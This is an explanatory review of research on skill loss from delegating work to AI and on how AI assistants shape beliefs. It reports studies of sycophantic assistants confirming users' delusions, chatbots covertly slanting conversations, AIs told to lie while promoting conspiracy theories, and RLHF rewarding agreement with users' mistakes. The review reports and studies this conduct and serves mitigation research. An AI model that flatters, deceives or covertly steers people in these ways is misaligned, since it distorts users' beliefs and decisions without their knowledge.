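Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who faces many similar tasks, does some alone and gives the rest to AI. The learner's skill is θ (theta), which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the best possible work without help. The share of tasks the learner delegates is p. Skill changes at the rate

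dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ].

The first term in the square brackets is learning. It depends on the share of tasks the learner still does alone, 1 − p, and on the remaining room for improvement, 1 − θ. The second term is forgetting, which grows with the share delegated and with the learner's current skill. Δ (delta) sets the strength of forgetting relative to learning. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows change near either end.

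Delegation changes at the rate

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²].

Here θₐ is the AI's skill on the same scale. The first square is the penalty for the learner's imperfect work, and the second is the penalty for the AI's. Delegation rises when the learner's penalty is larger and falls when the AI's is larger. κ (kappa) sets how fast people adjust.

Suppose an employer fixes p at 30% permanently, and Δ is 2. Skill then settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp) = 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54, whatever level it started from. A worker who started above that level loses some skill, but not all of it.

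The outcome changes when people compare results to decide how much to delegate. The equations then have two stable states: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. Between them, at θ = θₐ and p = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ), is a saddle point, an equilibrium from which a small change can send the learner toward either state. The boundary through this point is a tipping point in the strict sense, because it divides the starting positions that lead to full skill from those that lead to none.

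With an AI of skill 0.5, Δ = 2 and κ = 3, which are Huang and Vishnoi's default values, the saddle point is at skill 0.5 and delegation of one third. Three learners who all start with skill 0.40 fare very differently (the unit of time is arbitrary):

| Share delegated at the start | Skill at time 5 | Skill at time 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no AI later | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 15% | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 0.35 | 0.11 |

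The learner who starts at 15% improves fast enough to overtake the AI, and from then on delegates less and practises more. The learner who starts at 30% also improves at first, to about 0.43, but never catches up with the AI. The AI keeps looking like the better choice, so the learner keeps delegating more and eventually forgets faster than they learn.

The learner who delegates 30% does slightly better at first, with an average penalty of 0.33, against 0.36 for someone with the same skill who works alone. By time 10, the delegating learner's penalty is still at least 0.25, while that of the person who never used AI has fallen to about 0.01. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in their model, any learner who starts out worse than the AI gains from using it only temporarily, if at all, and eventually does worse than they would have without it.

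That proof assumes that anyone who practises for long enough becomes perfect, and so eventually outperforms any imperfect AI. This is plausible for school arithmetic but not for proving the Riemann hypothesis. If AI stays ahead of what any person could achieve, delegating does not make the work worse even in the long run, though people still lose the skill.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that better AI (a higher θₐ) never shrinks the region that leads to no skill, and that this region expands to cover everything as θₐ approaches 1. A learner who was outside the region can therefore end up inside it as AI improves, without changing any habits.

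### A threshold near 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, build a similar loop and add social pressure. H is human capability and D is the share of tasks people delegate, both between 0 and 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

In the first equation, α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting. People learn faster the more they already know, up to a point. ε is a small constant, 0.01, that lets someone with no capability start learning again. In the second equation, K is the AI's capability and γ is how strongly people respond when it exceeds their own. D̄ is the average delegation of everyone else, and δ is how strongly people copy it.

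Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with some random variation. They started with a capability of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their tasks. The AI could do only 70% of tasks, a limit the printed equations omit. Human capability stayed above 0.80 when AI capability was below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 when AI capability was 0.85, to 0.162 at 0.90 and to 0.045 at 0.95. The name "enrichment paradox" comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

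The 0.85 threshold depends partly on how the simulation was set up. In the equations, full capability without delegation stays stable until K reaches 1, but the simulated collapse comes earlier because random variation pushes people over the boundary. The simulated people also started at 0.8, so an AI below that level was worse than they were at the start, and one at 0.90 was better. A different starting point would probably move the threshold. When Park and colleagues varied the other settings, the threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92.

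Park and colleagues estimate K for real systems by dividing an AI's score on four professional tests by an expert's. GPT-4 had reached 0.86 by March 2023 and GPT-4.1 was at 0.96 in April 2025, and today's systems are stronger. Taken literally, these estimates mean the world passed the threshold more than three years ago. How soon a collapse would show depends on how fast people forget, and their estimated rates range from 0.047 per session for school mathematics to 0.002 per month for airline pilots.

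Each of those rates comes from a single number. In school mathematics, a trial found that scores were 17% lower after four sessions with AI, which gives a rate of −ln(0.83)/4 = 0.047 per session. A formula with one adjustable quantity can fit any single number exactly, so the fit is not evidence for the formula. For pilots, Park and colleagues treat a study in which 38% failed some basic tasks as showing a 38% loss of skill, but the share of pilots who failed does not measure how much skill they lost.

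Park and colleagues' larger test uses 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Their model, which has three adjustable quantities, accounts for about 95% of the variation in those scores. But the test uses internet use as a proxy for delegation, and nearly all the scores predate today's AI chatbots. Park and colleagues accept that the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the threshold itself. Huang and Vishnoi make no empirical claim for their numbers and use invented data to show how to fit their model.

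Park and colleagues also argue that the loss is practically irreversible, and that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their supplement says that climbing from zero capability to 0.5 takes about 2,000 time steps, which looks like a mistake. With delegation at zero and the paper's own values for α and ε, the learning equation gives about 92 steps, less than half the length of the simulation. Relearning in this model is slow but possible. People in the model stay in the low state because AI is better than they are, so they have no reason to start practising.

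### Which assumptions produce the collapse

In both models, people decide how much to delegate based on current results (and, in Park and colleagues' model, on what others do). Nobody delegates less in order to stay capable. Huang and Vishnoi test what happens if someone does by subtracting λ (lambda), the value a person puts on keeping the skill, inside the brackets of the delegation equation.

A small λ changes the outcome even when the AI is perfect. With θₐ = 1 and λ = 0.04, people cut back on delegation whenever their own penalty is below 0.04, meaning their skill is above 0.8. This restores the lasting state of full skill that perfect AI had ruled out. That state is hard to reach, because with Δ = 2 someone at skill 0.8 has to delegate less than about 11% of the work.

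Huang and Vishnoi also try two other remedies, having people respond more strongly when the AI does worse than they do and having teachers penalise AI work when they detect it. Both enlarge the region that leads to full skill while the AI still makes mistakes. Neither helps if the AI is perfect, because a perfect AI never does worse than the learner, and the penalty as they define it falls to zero as the AI's errors do. Of the three remedies, only valuing the skill for its own sake keeps working as AI improves. This motive is not unusual, since people still run long distances even though cars are faster.

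In these models, people also learn nothing from work they delegate. Huang and Vishnoi relax this assumption by letting learners study what the AI produces, with a strength β (unrelated to Park and colleagues' forgetting rate). Skill in the low state then settles at βθₐ/(β + Δ) instead of zero, where θₐ is the AI's skill, so a better AI raises it. If β and Δ are both 2 and θₐ is 0.9, skill settles at 0.45. Experiments can measure how much people learn from an AI's work.

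### People who are still learning

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two groups and gave both 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. One group had an AI assistant that could write all the code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to PPC Land. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

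Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| What the programmer did | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started alone, then relied on the AI more and more | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 min | 68% |
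| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 min | 86% |

Each pattern covers only a few people, and they chose their own way of working, so more curious programmers may have asked more questions. Still, the best scores came from people who let the AI write the code and then worked to understand it, which suggests that people can learn from work they delegate.

Larger experiments show the same split. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fractions, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the AI got 57% right and the others 74%. That comparison was flawed because the researchers had dropped everyone who solved fewer than three of the practice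 problems, and weak solvers with AI could pass that bar by copying. When they instead screened people with a test beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77% among 585 participants.

In that second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they scored 65%. Those who had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as people without AI. The lower scores seem to come from missed practice and less effort, since those who asked for answers also skipped more problems. A quarter of an hour is too short to forget fractions, so this is not the decay in the models. Participants earned the same whether or not they were right, so the results may not apply well to people with something at stake.

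Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews trials with mixed results. In one, Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students either GPT-4, a version of it that offered hints but withheld solutions, or no AI. Plain GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on the later exam by 17%. The hint version raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm to exam scores. Park and colleagues based their forgetting rate for school mathematics on this trial. However, the trial compared students who were learning with and without AI, so the 17% reflects how much less they learned, not how fast they forgot.

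In other trials, AI improved what people could do alone. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI judged their attempts and gave advice. Their skill rose by 0.98 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread of scores), which is a large effect. Fischer, Rau and Rilke had 334 university students prepare for an economics exam. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, from 190researchblog, reports that access to an AI tutor raised their results by 0.23 standard deviations compared with a textbook alone.

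In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let some undergraduates use ordinary AI tools while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision. Those students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

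The randomised trials show only indirectly that it matters a good deal whether the learner or the AI does the thinking, because researchers can assign a tool but not the way someone uses it. Many learners delegate when left to themselves. Fan cites an analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Claude, in about 47% of which the student gave an instruction and took the result. Beginners are also most at risk in Huang and Vishnoi's model, because the less skill someone has, the less delegation it takes to put them on the wrong side of the boundary.

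These trials mostly test whether delegation reduces learning. The loop also requires low skill to cause more delegation, and there is little evidence that it does. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who went on to ask for answers had scored about as well as everyone else on an earlier test, though that test may have been too easy to show a difference. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, against 3.86 for those who had not. Either the help held them back or weaker solvers were more likely to ask for it. The second explanation would support this step of the loop, but the raw comparison cannot show which is right.

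### People who already have the skill

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious spots. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it.

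A drop of six percentage points matters to patients because more cancers develop when doctors miss more adenomas. But the study was not randomized, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, and doctors may have chosen to use AI for particular cases. The reviewers found no other study that measured deskilling in clinicians directly.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. The difference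 between their rates before and after the AI period almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination.

Both studies report an odds ratio, where 1 means no change. It was 0.69 in the Polish study and 0.93 for experienced doctors in the Norwegian study. The Norwegian estimate has a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12, so a loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely there, but a smaller one is quite possible. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no benefit from the AI, which may mean they never came to rely on it. Some of the inexperienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase.

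In colonoscopy, AI adds a marker to the screen, but the doctor still steers the camera and looks at the picture, and so still gets a lot of practice. Colonoscopy is therefore a mild test of handing over a whole task, and nobody has yet tested a full handover over several years. The longest follow-up in the learning trials Fan reviews is 45 days. In that trial, people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test. Fan concludes that no existing study justifies a claim about whole populations in either direction, because the trials that measure skill are small and the large datasets on AI use do not measure it.

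### Which skills people need to keep

People can track reality and make choices without keeping every skill. For many skills, such as star navigation, it is enough that some people keep them, know they are the backup, and can step in quickly.

Other skills are harder to delegate. Shen and Tamkin distinguish four abilities in programming: writing code, reading it, finding errors in it, and understanding the ideas behind it. They expect the details of writing code to matter less as AI takes over that work, but people need the other three abilities to supervise the AI. Their quiz tested only those three, so the AI group scored lower on the abilities people need to use AI safely.

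The same division applies outside programming. Someone who takes medical or financial advice from an AI doesn't need to be able to produce it, but needs enough background to follow an explanation, notice when an answer doesn't fit their situation and ask a better question. To choose, they also have to know what they want and recognise whether they got it. A second doctor can check a diagnosis, but the patient still has to decide which risks are worth taking.

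Results from programmers who had AI write code and then questioned it suggest that people can keep the ability to judge work they no longer produce, though these results cover only half an hour. Most of the participants had also programmed for years, and they may have known what to ask because they had once written such code themselves. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them. A generation that never did so might not know where errors are likely to occur.

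Even if people kept their present skills, they could not check everything. An endoscopist who can find polyps alone can judge an AI that finds them, but a mathematician who practises every day still cannot follow 17 million lines of proof. For work beyond human ability, people depend on mechanical checks and on AI systems that expose each other's errors. Practice for such work still preserves people's ability to state the question properly and understand the answer.

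### Whether practice can keep them

Park and colleagues simulated a rule that people must do a fixed share of tasks without AI. With AI capability at 0.90, human capability fell from 0.8 to 0.159 without the rule. It ended at 0.218 when people did 10% of tasks alone, 0.305 at 20%, 0.418 at 30% and 0.528 at 40%. They recommend the 20% rule, one day without AI in a five-day week, because it preserves 92% more capability than no rule. But capability still falls to well under half its starting level under that rule, so in this model a weekly day without AI slows the collapse but does not prevent it.

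In the same simulations, human capability ended at 0.346 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, compared with 0.127 when it never failed. The failures help only because they force people to practise. Planned exercises would provide the same practice without the risk of the AI failing when people need it. The US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that pilots do more manual flying during quiet phases of a flight.

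Park and colleagues also tested the common hope that people who leave one skill to AI can spend the freed time on another. Overall capability rose slightly when AI was good at only one of two skills, but both skills collapsed when AI was good at both.

These results probably understate what practice can do. The simulated people practise whatever task comes up, while a good trainer picks the tasks that teach most. The simulation also counts all use of AI as lost practice, which the trials with hints and feedback contradict. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), a tutoring system for programmers, learners had to solve a third problem alone before they could move on. In a randomised trial with 54 learners, those using this system improved more than those using a plain chatbot or an AI acting as a teacher. Every group used AI, so the trial cannot show whether learners did better with AI than they would have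 without it.

Learning while using AI need not take much longer than delegating the work. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who had AI write the code and then questioned it took 24 minutes and scored 86% on a test of their understanding, while those who delegated everything took 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. But an employer who saw only the finished code and the time taken would not see this difference in understanding.

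A test without AI can distinguish people who use AI to support their practice from those who use it as a replacement. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results fit the idea that these contests admit the first group and screen out the second. If schools and employers rewarded results on tests like these, people would have a reason to keep practising even when AI does the everyday work better, the incentive missing from both models.

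## How AI assistants change individual beliefs and decisions

People who keep their skills can still end up with false beliefs if the AI they consult agrees with whatever they already think. Researchers call it sycophancy when an assistant endorses a wrong view that the user has stated or hinted at. People can also deliberately use AI to persuade others by instructing it to argue for a position, but sycophancy can arise from ordinary training without any such instruction.

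### From ratings to agreement

Companies turn a language model into an assistant partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer, then training the model to give answers like the preferred ones. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how a small bias in people's choices can grow during this training.

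Suppose a user's question reveals a false belief, and raters must choose between an answer that corrects it and one that goes along with it. They may favour the second because it seems kinder, or because they share the belief. Say they choose it 60% of the time.

The company then trains a preference model, which gives each answer a score, r, so that the differences in score match the raters' choices. In the usual formula, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

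1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

A 60% preference means that the agreeable answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the correction.

Finally, the company trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from the original model. In the idealised version, this multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. β (beta) sets how strongly the training favours high scores. In the example, each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. An assistant that originally agreed with the false belief 30% of the time would do so 39% of the time at β = 1 and 76% of the time at β = 5.

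If raters had preferred the correction 60% of the time, the same training at β = 5 would have cut the rate from 30% to about 5%. So training on approval makes an assistant more sycophantic only where raters reward agreement. The original model matters too, because training has little to amplify if the model almost never endorses the mistake. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier studies in which sycophancy grew with model size, so more capable models aren't necessarily safer, even though they know more.

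Researchers tested how often publicly available preference models reward agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added some pressure from the user, such as a wrong guess. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers got a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had an assistant write several answers to each question and kept the one with the top score. As the number of answers increased, the top-scoring answer became more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

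Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. They have not tested this, but chatbots collect that kind of rating through the thumbs-up button.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma and colleagues looked for harm of this kind in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for distortion of beliefs, value judgments and actions, the three parts of situational disempowerment. Letting a mistaken statistic pass counts as mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counts as severe. In a test, the stronger model's grades were within one level of human graders' more than 95% of the time.

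A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it but may use that power well. They counted disempowerment as actual only if the user showed signs of it in the conversation, such as acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

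| What the conversation contained | Share of conversations | Number in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that beliefs were actually distorted | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs of actions that did not fit the user's values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

Sharma and colleagues use 100 million as a cautious guess at how many conversations people have with a popular chatbot each day. Conversations with severe potential to distort value judgments or actions were rarer than those with severe potential to distort beliefs, but still more common than one in 10,000. The researchers think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, since many people never notice the harm or never return to the chat to mention it.

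These rates count conversations, so it is hard to tell how many people are affected. People who have 1,000 conversations a year, or about three a day, would average 0.76 with severe potential to distort beliefs. If such conversations fell at random among these users, just over half would have at least one a year. They seem more likely to be concentrated in a much smaller group who each have many, because the rates were higher among users who were in crisis, emotionally attached to the AI or dependent on it. But the study analyzed each conversation separately and could not follow users over time.

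Estimates of rare events are also sensitive to grading errors. If the grading model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

The problem was most common in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

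Typically, a user voiced a suspicion, Claude emphatically confirmed it, and the user built on that confirmation. Claude seldom invented the false beliefs itself. Some users became convinced that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. Others asked whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude answered confidently even though it knew the partner only from the user's account. Some sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

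To see whether the problem was growing, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the rise, because the rates also rose within those topics. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the increase took months, and a new model would have changed the rates immediately. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as Claude made fewer plain errors, people may have submitted fewer ratings about them, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

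Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those where they showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. They did so much less often where there were signs that they had acted against their values. This makes sense if people notice when a message they sent has gone badly but not when they have come to believe something false. A company that trained a model on these ratings alone would be rewarding conversations that leave users with false beliefs, the harm they are least able to report.

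Anthropic's own preference model showed little of the users' taste for disempowering replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies, generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to pick from them. The picks were about as disempowering as replies chosen at random. The model had learned to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which seems to have removed most of the incentive for disempowering replies without creating an incentive against them.

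### AI against professional persuaders

Sycophancy mostly strengthens what people already believe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can instead move people to a position that someone else has chosen, and compared it with strong human persuaders. In the first three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the average shift compared with people who chatted about something non-political.

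| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at key moments in their earlier chats. Of the people who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans.

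In the fourth experiment, the AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence, although their firm had raised money for that charity for years.

The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it wrote. Its average reply was 294 words long and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of *accurate* claims predicted persuasiveness less well.

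### Eight weeks of covert argument

In those experiments, people had agreed to hear an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot argues covertly during everyday use. They built a general-purpose assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For one group, the assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and after eight weeks people in one of them had a single conversation in which an AI argued openly against their view.

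The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error for the covert campaign runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so its true effect could be zero.

The covert assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. But lack of exposure does not fully explain the result. People whose usual topics gave the assistant more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people whose topics gave it the fewest, yet their views did not change more. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

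A side experiment suggests that a hidden slant works better when people raise the subject themselves. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which secretly gave half of them an unusually favourable picture of it. The slant moved their opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Assistants still get few such chances to persuade people about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom to vote for. People ask assistants about relationships and health far more often, and a slanted answer on those subjects would reach someone who had asked for advice.

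Users partly noticed the covert campaign. They rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it, but they trusted it as much as the other groups did and sent it about as many messages.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The same persuasive ability can make beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory explained their reasons to GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence against those reasons. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect persisted two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

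Later studies have reproduced the effect in harder conditions. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, when few facts were known. Belief in conspiracy theories about each event fell by about 7 points out of 100. A follow-up one to two months later gave mixed evidence on whether people had become less inclined to believe conspiracy theories about other events. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the method also works when people think the AI is a human. A separate team concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) that chatbots succeed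 despite being seen as AI.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and instructed an AI to argue for or against it, with permission to lie. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. People rated the AI that argued for the theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger.

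Two results suggest that truth still has some advantage. Sixteen percent of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. In a later experiment, people became much less willing to post in favour of a theory after the AI argued against it, but only slightly more willing after the AI argued for it.

### From better persuasion to lost judgment

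AI can now out-argue expert humans, at least in text, but this does not mean that people lose their own judgment. Someone who drops a false belief after hearing good evidence has used their judgment and understands reality better than before.

Worryingly, people seem to respond to bad evidence in much the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had made things up. In a single conversation, then, people's own judgment offers little protection, and the accuracy of their resulting beliefs depends on the AI's objective.

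After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims, and belief fell to almost 6 points below where it had started. So people can recover from a misleading conversation if another source challenges it soon afterwards. The danger is greater for someone who relies on one assistant for everything, or who uses several assistants with the same slant.

It therefore matters who sets the AI's aim. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That slant was easy to spot, but a subtler one might not be. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equally good AI, the companies that supply it could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Nobody chooses sycophancy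 as an aim, since it emerges from many small acts of approval.

Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. Neither effect on donations remained after about four and a half months. A person whose views drift back like this has not lost their judgment. Still, 1.9 points could decide a close vote, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated open conversations would accumulate.

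More capable models are not always more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Claude models were the most persuasive. A model's effect on beliefs can depend more on what its company trains it to refuse than on how capable it is. When Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories, three raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points.

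### How far persuasive power could go

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before general intelligence, as Krywko (2025) recalls in *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*. In these trials, AI was already more persuasive by text than the experts were. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average, and newer models have come out since.

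People who expect AI to be far more persuasive than the experiments found can point out that the experiments left out most of what might make it so. Participants talked for 14 minutes with an AI they had no history with. An assistant that has known someone for years could choose the arguments most likely to move that person and repeat them many times. Companies could also train models specifically to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not do. The worst conversations in Sharma and colleagues' data ended with people leaving partners or moving house because of beliefs that Claude had confirmed. But many of those people already held the belief and wanted to hear that it was true, so their cases do not show that AI could implant any belief in anyone.

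There is also good evidence that AI's persuasive advantage may be limited. If the advantage comes from making more claims, it should have diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, another 10 points would take more than 500 claims, or over three hours of conversation at the experiment's pace. This rough extrapolation would not hold if future systems found better arguments instead of more of them. But the AI showed no sign of having better arguments than coached debaters when speed and length were equal.

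Strongly held views are also harder to move. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes six-minute chats that shifted support for American presidential candidates by nearly 4 points out of 100, much less than the shifts on British policy. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that an AI could make people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but could not make them more confident, even when told to. This casts some doubt on the fear that agreeable assistants harden everyone's opinions, though it may not hold for lonely or distressed people who seek confirmation.

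Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but that frequent users were harder to persuade. Frequent use may teach people when to doubt an AI, or people who were already hard to persuade may use it more.

This evidence suggests that present methods are unlikely to give AI unlimited persuasive power. It does not rule out a lasting influence on people who confide in one assistant every day, because the longest of these experiments ran for eight weeks and used deliberately weak persuasion.

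### Changes that reduce the harm

Developers can correct the bias directly in training by subtracting a fixed penalty from an answer's score whenever the answer endorses a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making sycophancy worse. In the example with a 60% preference, it is 0.41, which cancels the raters' bias and leaves the assistant agreeing 30% of the time, as it did originally. A larger penalty would push the rate lower. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their version, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the score reduced sycophancy. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and an assistant trained to score well may learn to flatter in ways that the detector misses.

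Instructing a model to use only accurate arguments can also help. When Costello and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its power to argue against them barely changed. Limited to true facts, it sometimes started defending a theory and ended up arguing against it. The remaining effect came largely from true facts chosen to mislead, which are harder for a fact-checker to catch. GPT-5.2's built-in reluctance is a sturdier safeguard, because whoever writes a model's instructions could remove this one.

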